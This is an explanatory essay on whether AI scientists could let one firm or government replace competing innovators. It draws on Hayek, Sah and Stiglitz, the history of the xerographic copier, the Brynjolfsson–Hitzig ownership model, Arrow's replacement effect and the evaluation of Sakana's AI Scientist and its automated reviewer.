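# Whether automated AI research makes centralized innovation viable

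## What does it mean to centralize innovation, and why has it been hard?

Innovation is centralized when one organization chooses, funds, tests and applies most of the new ideas in an industry or a whole economy. Market economies usually divide this work among many firms that pursue different ideas, investors who disagree about which ones to fund, and customers who decide which results survive. Governments and very large companies have sometimes tried to centralize it, with some famous successes and many disappointments.

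Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of whether innovation can be centralized. Developers now build AI scientists, systems that generate hypotheses, plan and run experiments, and interpret the results with little human help. A firm or government with enough of them might no longer need rivals to innovate. Whether that is right depends on what rivals contribute to innovation, and economists had worked out much of the answer before AI scientists existed.

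### Inventions, innovations and controllers

An invention is a new idea that works, and it becomes an innovation when it is put to use as a new product or method. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), an international handbook for measuring innovation, does not count a prototype as an innovation until somebody puts it to use or makes it available to users. A laboratory that has proved a new battery chemistry works may still need a factory, a safety approval and a willing carmaker before anyone drives with the battery. According to the manual, the value of an innovation is also uncertain beforehand, and people can judge it fully only some time after implementation. An organization that wants to centralize innovation therefore takes on much more than research.

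The controller is the single firm, government or group that decides which research goes ahead and owns the results. One example is a dominant firm such as AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the US telephone network until 1984, made its own equipment and had its own research arm, Bell Labs. Another is a government such as that of the Soviet Union, whose officials directed the country's computing industry from Moscow. AT&T was less centralized because it controlled one industry in an economy full of other firms that it could buy from, copy and hire from, while Soviet planners had few independent firms at home to learn from. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, placed monopoly halfway between competition and central planning for roughly this reason. A controller may well have many laboratories and let them argue, but one body has the last word on which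 ideas get money and which get used.

### Four jobs that rivalry does

Rivalry produces different attempts at the same problem and gives each idea several possible funders. It tests ideas against physical reality and customers, and it displaces firms that cling to old methods. All of this happened with the plain-paper office copier, whose history Smithsonian magazine's *Making Copies* tells in detail.

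In 1950, 3M brought out the Thermo-Fax, a copier that shone infrared light through a document onto heat-sensitive paper. Competitors followed with the Verifax, the Copease, the Dial-A-Matic Autostat and others. All of them needed expensive treated paper, and the copies smelled bad and curled up. Chester Carlson, who worked in patents in New York, had begun working on a different approach in 1937. He chose it partly because the big photographic companies already occupied the obvious route, ordinary photography, and he reasoned that if it could do the job, they would have found out already. In his process, a plate is charged with static electricity in the dark, and a lens projects the page onto it. Light drains the charge where the page is white, and the charge remains where there is ink. Powder with the opposite charge sticks where the charge remains, and heat then fuses the powder to a sheet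 of ordinary paper.

He then looked for funding, but more than 20 corporations turned him down, including IBM, General Electric, Eastman Kodak and RCA. So did the National Inventors Council, a US government body that screened inventions, according to the American Physical Society. In 1944 the Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Ohio, agreed to invest, but it allotted only $3,000 that year. One of its engineers later guessed that at least half of the people who knew about the project thought it was stupid. In 1947 Haloid, a small photographic-supply company that later became Xerox, paid $10,000 for a one-year license because its president wanted a line of business that Kodak, a much larger company in the same city, did not already dominate.

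Battelle and Haloid need not have been wiser than the rest, because the number of funders matters even when all of them judge equally well. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows this with a small model in which any judge accepts a given project with probability p. In a "polyarchy", two firms judge independently, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other. The project fails only if both reject it, so its chance of acceptance is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². In a hierarchy, a lower bureau and then a higher one must both approve the project, so the chance is p². The chance is therefore higher in the polyarchy by 2p(1 − p), which is above zero unless the judges are certain to accept or certain to reject.

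If each judge accepts 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the polyarchy accepts 91% of the good projects and 51% of the bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 49% and 9%. If 10 projects in every 100 are good, the polyarchy therefore accepts about four more good projects than the hierarchy and about 38 more bad ones. It does better only if a good project earns more than nine times what a bad one loses. A cheap first look at an odd idea with an enormous possible market, like Carlson's, plausibly meets that condition. A new type of nuclear reactor might not, in which case the hierarchy's caution is worthwhile.

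The same arithmetic has a larger effect with more judges. If each funder had a 5% chance of saying yes to Carlson, a single funder would probably have rejected him, while 20 independent funders would have given him a 64% chance of at least one yes. Funders who all reason alike would add little to one another. The model doesn't strictly require separate owners, however. Sah and Stiglitz also apply their analysis to the inside of large businesses, and a controller could set up several panels, any one of which could approve a project alone. Sah and Stiglitz also point out that the two structures would perform identically if judgment were perfect, so the case for many funders depends on judges making mistakes.

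Testing took longer than anything else. Haloid's first machine, the Model A of 1949, needed about four dozen manual operations per copy, and all the early testers sent it back. It survived because it turned out to be good at making cheap masters for offset printing. Haloid then spent another ten years and many millions of dollars on problems that no theory had settled. The powder had to melt quickly without smearing and be brittle without fouling the machine. The light-sensitive drum needed cleaning between copies, and the engineers, who worked above a fur shop, tried beaver and raccoon before they found that the back fur of New Zealand rabbits worked. The finished machine, the 914, reached its first customer in March 1960, and use far exceeded the forecasts. Carlson had worried that few businesses would need even 100 copies a day, and Haloid's engineers thought the heaviest users might make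 500. The first companies to get the machine made 2,000 to 3,000 a day.

The earlier copiers then disappeared because their customers left, and neither 3M nor the other manufacturers had to agree to it. A controller that owned the Thermo-Fax, the Verifax and Carlson's patent would have had to decide to make its own older products worthless, against the advice of the managers who ran those lines.

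The copier is a success picked with hindsight, so it doesn't show how many good ideas were abandoned after twenty refusals. It also took more than 22 years to get from Carlson's first patent application to the first delivery, and firms spent money on half a dozen inferior machines in the meantime. A controller that recognized the idea's value in 1938 could have saved most of that time and money. But IBM, Kodak and a government panel all had the chance to recognize it and did not.

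### Knowledge that no one holds in one place

Hayek begins his explanation of why a single authority struggles by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, for example that selenium conducts electricity better when light falls on it. Hayek granted that a group of well-chosen experts might command the best of this knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. The other kind is knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, for example that a machine is idle, a warehouse has surplus stock, or a cargo ship is about to leave half empty. Almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has.

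Such knowledge is hard to convey to a central board. Statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a decision. Much of the knowledge is also out of date by the time anyone reports it. Hayek concluded that decisions had to stay with the person on the spot, and that prices could supply the information that person lacked. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users around the world economize on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. Some people expect AI to overturn this argument by gathering and processing the data centrally, as Alibaba founder Jack Ma does in remarks quoted by Conversable Economist.

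In 1945 Hayek was writing mainly about knowledge that somebody already has. His 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002 in English translation), went further and described competition as a way to find facts that would otherwise stay unknown or at least unused. He compared it to sports and examinations, which would be absurd to hold if we knew the winner in advance. The demand for office copies is an example. The figure of 2,000 copies a day came into existence only when the machine arrived. Before 1960 nobody had it, neither Carlson nor Haloid nor, presumably, the office workers themselves, so no planner could have collected it.

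This is the harder of Hayek's two points for a controller to answer, though it does not settle the matter. A controller can also put a machine in an office and count the copies, but it may lack the variety of outsiders who insist on trials that it thinks pointless. Hayek accepted that no one can verify the merits of competition in the cases where it is interesting, because that would require knowing the undiscovered facts. He also said in the lecture that he would not go into competition's role in technological progress, so anyone who applies the argument to research is extending it. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013), a reappraisal of Hayek, includes that extension in the case for free markets, where competition is supposed both to use scattered knowledge and to create new knowledge through innovation.

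Some knowledge is also hard to collect because it is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. Hayek observed that people largely cannot recite their particular combination of skills in detail or report it to a government agency. He thought much of it is an ability to notice certain conditions when they arise. For example, the fur shop owner's father, who sewed Haloid's cleaning brushes by hand, had a feel for pelts. A firm could have hired him or put an apprentice beside him, but it could not have acquired his skill by sending him a questionnaire. Tacit knowledge therefore moves mostly when people move, and a controller that wants it has to bring in the people who have it or let its own staff learn by doing.

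### Catching up and the frontier

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues from history that central direction suits countries catching up with known technology but fails at the frontier, where nobody knows what will work. His main example is Soviet computing. After Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin's flight, prominent economists such as Paul Samuelson expected the Soviet economy to overtake the American one. Nikita Khrushchev built a counterpart to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, and it had plenty of scientific talent. But government officials in Moscow directed all of its work, while inventors in Silicon Valley moved between start-ups that were running many experiments at once. In Frey's account, Soviet planners could manage standardized production because they had benchmarks for judging factories, but they had no such benchmarks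 when the technology was uncertain. The Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off.

The Soviet Union differed from the United States in so many ways that this comparison alone proves little, but Frey finds a similar pattern in democracies. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, thanks to close coordination between firms and their suppliers, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. Japan then lost ground when the advantage shifted to software and to start-ups such as Microsoft. French planners did well with predictable technology and badly with computers.

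Sputnik is hard for the theory to explain, because satellites were at the technological frontier in 1957. In *Innovation and Dynamism*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai made a narrower claim, that the socialist system could at most develop new military products and that every revolutionary civilian product came from capitalism. One way to reconcile Sputnik with the theory is that a state can specify a military goal in advance and is the only customer for the result, whereas no one could have specified the copier or the personal computer in advance.

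AT&T allows a tighter comparison, within one country and one industry. A court case led to the breakup of the Bell System in 1984. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) reports that patenting in the affected fields then grew by 19% more than in comparable fields that had previously followed a very similar trend. That is about 1,000 more patents a year, and they covered a wider range of technology. Bell Labs' own output of important patents did not suffer. These figures are only a rough guide to innovation, because patents count inventions and many can be of little value. Frey describes Chinese officials who chased patent counts and got a flood of low-value filings.

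An earlier ruling suggests that Bell's market dominance had been holding outsiders back. In 1956 Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found a lasting rise in inventions that built on those patents, but only outside telecommunications. Free access probably did so little within telecommunications because Bell still dominated that market, and outsiders could be left with nobody to sell to.

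### Three standards of viability

Whether centralized innovation is "viable" depends on what it has to achieve, and people who disagree about it often have different standards in mind.

The lowest standard is that the controller keeps producing new products and methods and getting them into use, as the Bell System did for decades. That may be enough for a government that holds power by means other than innovation, or a monopolist whom nobody can challenge, to carry on indefinitely, even if the public would have been better off with rivals.

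A more demanding standard is that the controller matches rivals who have the same AI. Equal access to AI is essential for separating the effect of centralization from the effect of the AI. Suppose that a controller with AI scientists develops twice as many useful drugs in a decade as today's whole pharmaceutical industry. If competing firms with the same systems would have developed three times as many as today's industry, the gain came from the AI, and centralization left the public with a third fewer drugs than it could have had. Hayek applied the same standard in defending markets, insisting that they be judged against the available alternatives rather than an ideal. A fair test covers the whole industry over many years and includes what people end up using as well as what laboratories find.

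The highest standard requires the controller to outdo those rivals. Centralization itself then has to add something, for instance by avoiding duplicated work or combining results that competitors would keep secret from one another. A controller that reliably outdoes its rivals could become the only one through competition alone, while one that merely matches them needs some other advantage, such as a law, a patent or a head start, to remain the only one.

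## Why might automation let one controller replace a market of rivals?

A controller has usually been at a disadvantage against a market of rivals because much of the useful knowledge was in other people's heads, and the people at the top could not have processed all of it anyway. AI may reduce both problems. AI researchers are also easier to copy than human ones and cannot resign, so a firm made up of them might avoid some of the usual troubles of large organizations.

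In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig turned the part about knowledge into a mathematical model. The model is about who should own things such as shops and machines, so it applies only loosely to research. But it shows what AI would have to change for central control to become the better arrangement.

### A café chain with two managers

The simplest version has two local managers and a headquarters. In one of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples, each manager runs a café and headquarters is the chain's central office. Headquarters owns both cafés under centralized ownership, while under decentralized ownership each manager owns the one she runs.

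Ownership matters because contracts cannot cover everything. A franchise contract, for example, cannot specify how hard a manager should work at learning what her neighborhood likes to eat. She decides that herself and bears the cost, and the parties bargain over the income later. If she owns her ovens, she can carry on alone if the bargaining fails, so she can hold out for a good share of what her effort has produced. Without that option, she has less reason to make the effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare the two forms of ownership by their surplus, the income that everyone's efforts produce minus the cost of those efforts.

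The comparison depends on two numbers:

- **λ (lambda) is the coordination gain.** It measures how much more a little extra effort produces when both cafés are under joint direction than when only one is available. If λ is 1, there is no gain. If it is 1.5, the same effort produces half as much again, perhaps because a dish that sells well in one café can go on the menu in the other.
- **α (alpha) is local autonomy.** It is the fraction of her effort's value that a manager could still realize without headquarters. If α is 0, her effort is worthless outside the chain, and if α is 1, she does just as well alone.

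The parties divide the income by the Shapley value, a standard rule in bargaining theory. It pays each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In three of the six orders, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because in the model, the two managers cannot team up without headquarters. In one order, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two, she joins last, and ownership makes no difference because all three parties and both cafés are present.

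Let v be the value of a little more effort by the manager when she works with headquarters and only her own café is available. If headquarters owns both cafés, her extra effort is worth λv in one order out of six and nothing in the three where she is alone, so her reward is λv/6. If she owns her café, she gets v/6 plus αv/2. Centralized ownership therefore gives her the stronger motive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, and multiplying by six gives the condition:

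λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters has at least as strong a motive to invest when it owns everything, so this condition is enough to make the centralized surplus larger. If α is 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.6, so coordination must make effort more than 60% more productive. If managers could keep half the value of their effort on their own, λ would have to exceed 2.5. Centralization can also produce the larger surplus below these thresholds, for example when headquarters' investment matters much more than the managers'.

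### What happens when knowledge can move

In the example so far, headquarters could run the cafés without knowing what only the managers know. Hayek argued that headquarters usually needs that knowledge, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, her local knowledge, and assume that a café earns nothing without it.

Suppose first that nobody can transfer this knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager cooperates, it can run only her café, so the coordination gain no longer affects the bargain. The manager's reward is v/6 if headquarters owns the café and v/6 + αv/2 if she owns it, while headquarters has the same incentive either way. Decentralized ownership is therefore better whenever a manager can earn anything alone, however large λ is.

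AI changes this result if it can turn local knowledge into something headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways it already does this. Software converts paper archives into searchable data. Models learn know-how from records of people at work, such as transcripts, eye-tracking and driving data. In fraud detection, for instance, models also find patterns that no human could have listed. Some of Hayek's own examples of local knowledge, such as surplus stock and half-empty trucks, are now visible in a large retailer's data. Once the knowledge can move to headquarters along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

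But AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters has a lot of tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions just follow the franchise manual. A restaurant owner with powerful AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. This would raise α in the model. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the coordination gain needed for centralization would rise from 1.6 to 2.8.

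Brynjolfsson and Hitzig anticipate this and reply that the center still wins where the assets depend heavily on one another. So the outcome depends on whether AI raises λ by more than it raises α, and the model does not determine which rises more. There is some reason to expect a large rise in α in research. Goldfarb cites an innovation challenge in which individuals with AI matched teams without it.

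### How much can headquarters process?

Even if all the knowledge reaches headquarters, somebody there has to use it. In the larger version of the model there are N managers, each with one asset, and headquarters can process only K of these assets. The gain λ arises only for those K. If all the managers are alike, centralized ownership is better when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two managers and a headquarters that can process both assets, this reduces to the earlier condition. With ten managers and α at 0.2, the second factor is about 1.24. If headquarters can process only two of the ten assets, N/K is 5 and λ must exceed about 6.2, which few businesses could expect to reach. If it can process five, the threshold falls to about 2.5. If it can process all ten, the threshold is about 1.24, which requires only a fairly modest gain from coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue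 that AI is raising K through models that take in more text at once, run faster and look up facts in very large databases.

The model probably exaggerates the penalty for low capacity. It assumes that a café headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing when headquarters and the café's manager work together. A sensible headquarters would leave that café to its manager, who would produce as much as she would with any single café. With that change, the threshold at a capacity of two is about 2.2 instead of 6.2. If so, limited attention was a weaker obstacle to centralization than the formula suggests, and removing it makes less difference.

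Automation may also increase the number of decisions to make along with the capacity to make them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines can multiply the contingencies that other machines have to consider. If AI scientists produce ten times as many promising projects, N, the number of assets, might grow from 10 to 100. A headquarters that can now process ten assets instead of two would then handle 10% of the total, down from 20%.

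### Running known assets or finding new ones

The model's biggest omission for studying innovation is discovery, because every asset in it already exists. The parties decide who controls the cafés and how hard to work at running them, but they can't invent a new kind of café and never have to decide whether an untried idea deserves money.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence has the same limitation. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Across US retailing, the share of the four largest firms rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These cases show that information technology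 can move routine decisions to the center, but they have little to do with developing products that nobody has sold before.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decisions may be better in periods of "turbulence, innovation or uncertainty", when quick reactions to local information are especially valuable. They present this as a feature of the transition to powerful AI, and expect much more centralization in the end. But this exception covers most of the subject for anyone asking about innovation, and the period of innovation may not end if automated research works as its developers hope.

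Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, used a computer simulation to compare a planner with two kinds of market in artificial economies of 150 sectors. The planner did better every time. Its average loss, a combined score for failures such as unmet needs and inequality, was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of the two markets. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favored the planner. For example, about 41% of sectors in a typical run had no firm assigned to them, which put the markets at a disadvantage. The simulation represents innovation only as a penalty that grows when the economy is under stress, and neither the planner nor the firms can search for new products. The result therefore shows that a planner can distribute known goods under favorable rules, but not that it can develop new ones.

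### The fully automated firm

A bolder case for one controller comes from *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers. The argument starts from an imagined company in which AI does every job, including the chief executive's. Patel gave the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

Unlike a human firm, an automated firm could copy its best engineer as many times as it could pay for the computing power, and the copies would have the original's tacit knowledge as well as its training. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. A central AI at the top of the firm, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, would send out specialized copies of itself and absorb what they learned. Haloid had to find a man with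 a feel for pelts to make its brushes, but if one AI in an automated firm acquired such a skill, all the others could have it too.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar argument in economic terms. The limits on the growth of human firms seem to come from human nature, and a firm can copy an improvement in one AI agent to all the others. Patel adds that AI employees would have no private interests at odds with the company's. If so, a controller could run an enormous laboratory without the managers and reports that slow down a human one.

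However, rivals with the same AI could also copy their best researchers. Copying makes every automated firm more productive, so it does not by itself favor having only one. A single controller's advantage over several automated firms is access to whatever they would have kept from one another.

Rivals can duplicate one another's work, most clearly when experiments fail, because companies have little reason to tell competitors about failures. If five drug companies each test the same thousand compounds and find that none works, they have run 5,000 tests to learn what a single controller could have learned from 1,000. The controller could have run the other 4,000 on different compounds. It could also combine half-finished results, such as one company's drug and another's way of getting it into cells, without negotiating a license. The controller's advantage is smaller if the rivals were trying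 different things anyway, or if repeating one another's tests helped them catch mistakes.

Regulators have already weighed such savings against the loss of a competitor. In 2003 and 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed a merger between Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme replacement treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. It decided not to challenge the merger. The economist Carl Shapiro argues in *Competition and Innovation* (2012) that regulators should presume that such a merger reduces innovation unless the companies show an offsetting benefit, such as better research from combining their skills. If the companies had stayed separate, the first to succeed would still have faced the risk of a better treatment from the second. A controller that claims to save duplicated work should likewise have to show an offsetting benefit in every field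 it takes over.

Larger firms also gain more from the same improvement. A method that saves a dollar per unit is worth $10 million a year to a firm that makes ten million units, but only $1 million to one that makes a million. Shapiro accepts that this can give large firms more reason to improve their processes. He also accepts that rapid imitation discourages research. A sole controller has no rivals to imitate it. Rivals can get part of the same benefit by licensing their inventions to one another, though negotiating the licenses takes time.

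### Researchers who cannot leave

Human researchers who think their employer is making a mistake can leave. The "Traitorous Eight", one of Patel's examples of teams worth copying, left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to found a competitor, Fairchild. A firm's AI researchers cannot resign and take their knowledge to an investor. Patel expects that know-how and data would then become the firm's main protection against competitors.

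This is an advantage for the controller but may be a loss for everyone else. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before she left and founded Thinking Machines. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company trained its first model from scratch and is focusing on letting customers adapt it rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Under a controller that nobody could leave, this approach would have needed the controller's approval. It is too early to know whether the approach is good, but when people can leave, nobody has to agree on that before they try it.

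The best reply is that people often leave because the company misjudged their idea, and AI might judge it better. A reader made this argument in response to an essay from the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that supports philosophically minded technologists. Many start-ups did something that a big firm already had the tools to do, and that some of its employees wanted to do. An AI that evaluated internal proposals well could stop the firm from wasting good ones. This would help with ideas whose merit is visible in advance, but less with ideas like Carlson's, which looked poor to almost everyone until a machine was in an office.

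### Would one firm absorb the others?

Patel asks why an automated company would pay another firm's markup when it could copy the necessary workers itself. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because buying everything on the market is costly, since buyers have to find suppliers, agree on terms and enforce contracts. Firms grow when organizing work internally becomes cheaper, and AI could make it cheaper because copies of one AI could communicate with almost no misunderstanding.

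But AI can also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect this to shrink many firms, especially in fields where knowledge changes quickly. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for such arrangements, so they have an interest in the answer, but they identify a gap in the case for a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that 100 units dealing directly with one another need 9,900 one-way links, while a headquarters needs only 100, one to each unit. Klein and Wieczorek get a similar saving without common ownership by using a shared technical standard. Each independent supplier connects to the standard once and can then work with all the others.

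The saving disappears if checking the suppliers' work becomes too expensive, or if the owner of the standard starts charging others to use it. Research is often hard to check, so common ownership may keep an advantage there. But rivals who cooperate can get some of the coordination gain λ, so only the part that requires common ownership supports having a single controller.

Patel's argument supports much larger firms, but it still assumes a market around them, and he does not predict one giant firm. A company needs an outside measure of whether its internal plans succeed, and in a market economy that measure is profit and loss. A firm that grows too large may become very good at pursuing targets that no longer match what customers want. Patel also expects a new conflict of interest between AI executives who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing.

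### Knowledge that appears only when somebody acts

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the essay that drew the reader's reply, disputes Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's conclusion. It argues that moving existing knowledge to the center would not be enough because competition also creates knowledge, as Hayek had said in his 1968 lecture. Even an entrepreneur who fails shows that people will not buy a certain product at a certain price.

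The essay's main example is the Walkman. Before Sony launched this portable tape player in 1979, its market research consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. Co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and went ahead despite the rest of the company's objections. The essay argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because people came to want one partly because it existed.

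*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* contends that AI models compress patterns from data that markets produced, so they can choose well among known possibilities but cannot supply new ones, as entrepreneurs do. It adds that the models lack information about what people would have given up to get something, because only competitive bidding reveals it.

A controller's best answer is to run its own trials, perhaps of a thousand products at once. It could have tested the copier this way. An AI scientist that runs experiments also gets new data from the world, so it doesn't depend only on old text. Morita could act on his hunch about the Walkman because he was at the top of a large company and had the authority to overrule it. His case shows that somebody must be free to act on a hunch, which is possible in principle under one controller. A controller that is a firm within a wider economy can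 still see other people's prices, but a government that owned everything would find those prices harder to replace.

This answer leaves open who would champion a product that most insiders oppose, as Morita did with the Walkman. Sony's research department and most of its managers opposed it. A controller run by people like them, or by AI trained on their reports, would have had no reason to include it among the thousand trials. In a market, a competitor could have launched it anyway. Cheap trials reduce this problem, since a controller that can afford to test almost everything doesn't need to choose well, but they help much less with expensive products such as aircraft.

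The objection also applies more strongly to some fields than to others. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which argues for spreading AI widely, concedes that chess and mathematics contain no hidden local knowledge. The rules are the same everywhere, and anyone can state the goal. In such fields a controller would lose nothing by being far from customers. The company's counterexample is Toyota, which put expert craftsmen back on its highly automated production lines in 2014 to keep learning. But Toyota is itself an enormous company, so its decision suggests that a controller would need people close to the work, which is a weaker requirement than needing rivals.

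Another reader of the Cosmos Institute essay observed that the argument explains why an economy will not become totally planned, but does not rule out one far more centralized than today's. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict only this greater centralization.

### Why make your own products worthless?

A controller that could find a better product may still not want to introduce it. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a monopolist has a weaker incentive to innovate than a competitive firm because it already profits from the old way of doing things. Economists call this the replacement effect.

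Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its present product. A new product would earn 120 but make the old one worthless, and the research would cost 50. The incumbent would spend 50 to raise its earnings by 20, leaving it 30 worse off. An entrant with no existing product would spend 50 to gain the whole 120, leaving it 70 better off. Only the entrant would therefore do the research.

The entrant's research in this example may not benefit society overall. The entrant takes 100 of its 120 in profit from the incumbent, so the two firms' combined profits rise by only 20, while the research cost 50. The investment is worthwhile for society if customers gain at least 30 beyond what they pay. Customers surely gained far more from the plain-paper copier than its makers did, but they might not gain enough from a slightly better razor. A controller would reject either kind of project if it would lose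 more in old profits than the project brought in.

AI weakens the replacement effect by making research cheaper. If automation cut the cost in the example from 50 to 15, the incumbent would be 5 better off and would go ahead. However, introducing a new product also means building factories and retraining staff, and automated research does not make those cheap. A total cost of 25 would stop the incumbent again, while an entrant would still earn 95.

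The old product may also keep some of its customers. If it still earned 40 after the launch, the incumbent would earn 160 in total, a gain of 60, which would justify spending 50. A monopolist can set the two prices together so that neither product undercuts the other, which rivals cannot do. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse for this reason. In its model, when the new product is better, a monopolist has more incentive to develop it than a firm that would have to compete with a separate seller of the old one.

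Fear of a competitor would remove the problem. If an entrant is about to launch the new product, the incumbent will lose its 100 whatever it does, so it is choosing between 120 and nothing. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist could have reason to outspend more efficient rivals in a race for a patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that this holds only if the patent can't be sold, and that if it can, the more efficient entrant always wins the race. Whichever of them is right, the motive comes from having rivals, so it can push a dominant firm to innovate but not a controller that has replaced the whole market.

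Experience with human firms supports the worry. Shapiro reviews evidence that companies under competitive pressure are more efficient and that those sheltered from it are rarely at the cutting edge. Studies of how market concentration affects research spending are much less conclusive, partly because successful inventors often end up dominating their markets. Shapiro also mentions that Intel found it very difficult to pursue two competing processor designs at once. An automated firm might find that easier, because its teams would not have careers at stake.

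The replacement effect, however, comes from the owner's interest in the 100 it already earns, not from staff defending their departments. Perfectly loyal AI researchers would serve that interest more faithfully than human ones. A controller can avoid the effect only if it has a different goal. A government, for instance, could count the benefit to users and order the new product even if its own factories lost money. But its officials would have to care about that benefit and know how much users would value something they had never seen.

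## What can automated research systems do today?

A controller could do without rivals only if AI scientists can do the work of the rivals' researchers. In parts of mathematics and computing, AI already does some of that work better than people. In machine learning, it can take a project from first idea to finished paper, although the best-documented papers are modest. In biology, it has proposed treatments that later worked in cells. How far AI has got in a field seems to depend more on how easy the answers are to check than on how hard they are to find.

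### From an idea to a finished paper

The AI Scientist is a system that writes research papers about machine learning, a field in which most experiments run entirely on computers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March. They built it at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and at universities in Britain and Canada, and it uses existing language models for the reasoning at every step.

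A person names a subfield, and the system builds an archive of possible projects. Each entry has a title, an explanation of why the idea is interesting and a plan for testing it. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, and drops ideas that are too similar to published work.

Next it writes code and runs the experiments. In the simpler version, people supply a working program and the system follows its plan from start to finish. In the more ambitious version, the system writes the program itself and tries many variants in a branching search. It first gets a basic program to run, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Each stage starts from the best program of the previous stage, and the system takes notes after every experiment to help plan later ones. This makes the process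 a closed loop, meaning that the results of one experiment automatically shape the next.

To write the paper, the system fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and graphs. It searches the literature in up to 20 rounds for work to cite and must give a reason for each citation. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, then produces five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

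### How good is the automated reviewer?

Yamada and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and compared its decisions with the real ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. Random guessing gives about 50%. The reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025, which its underlying model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment, at a different conference, that measured how much they agreed with one another.

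Although these averages are equal, the automated reviewer is much more lenient than the human reviewers. It rejected only 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted, but it accepted 52% of those that the conference had rejected. The human reviewers rejected 52% of the accepted papers and accepted 17% of the rejected ones.

If 10 papers in every 100 are good, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of the good ones and 47 of the bad ones. Human reviewers would accept about 5 good and 15 bad. Choosing between them is much like choosing between Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy and hierarchy, and the more lenient reviewer is better only if following up a bad paper takes few resources. A controller that generated thousands of papers and pursued every one its reviewer accepted would spend most of its effort on bad ideas. The leniency also matters for the finding that papers scored better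 when the system used newer models or more computing power, because the automated reviewer gave those scores.

### The workshop test

Human reviewers have also judged The AI Scientist's work. With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. The workshop's reviewers assessed 43 papers and knew that some came from an AI, but not which ones.

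One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, the paper tested an extra training rule meant to keep a sequence-processing network's internal representations consistent from one step to the next. The rule did not produce the improvement the system had hypothesized, which fit the workshop's focus on disappointing results.

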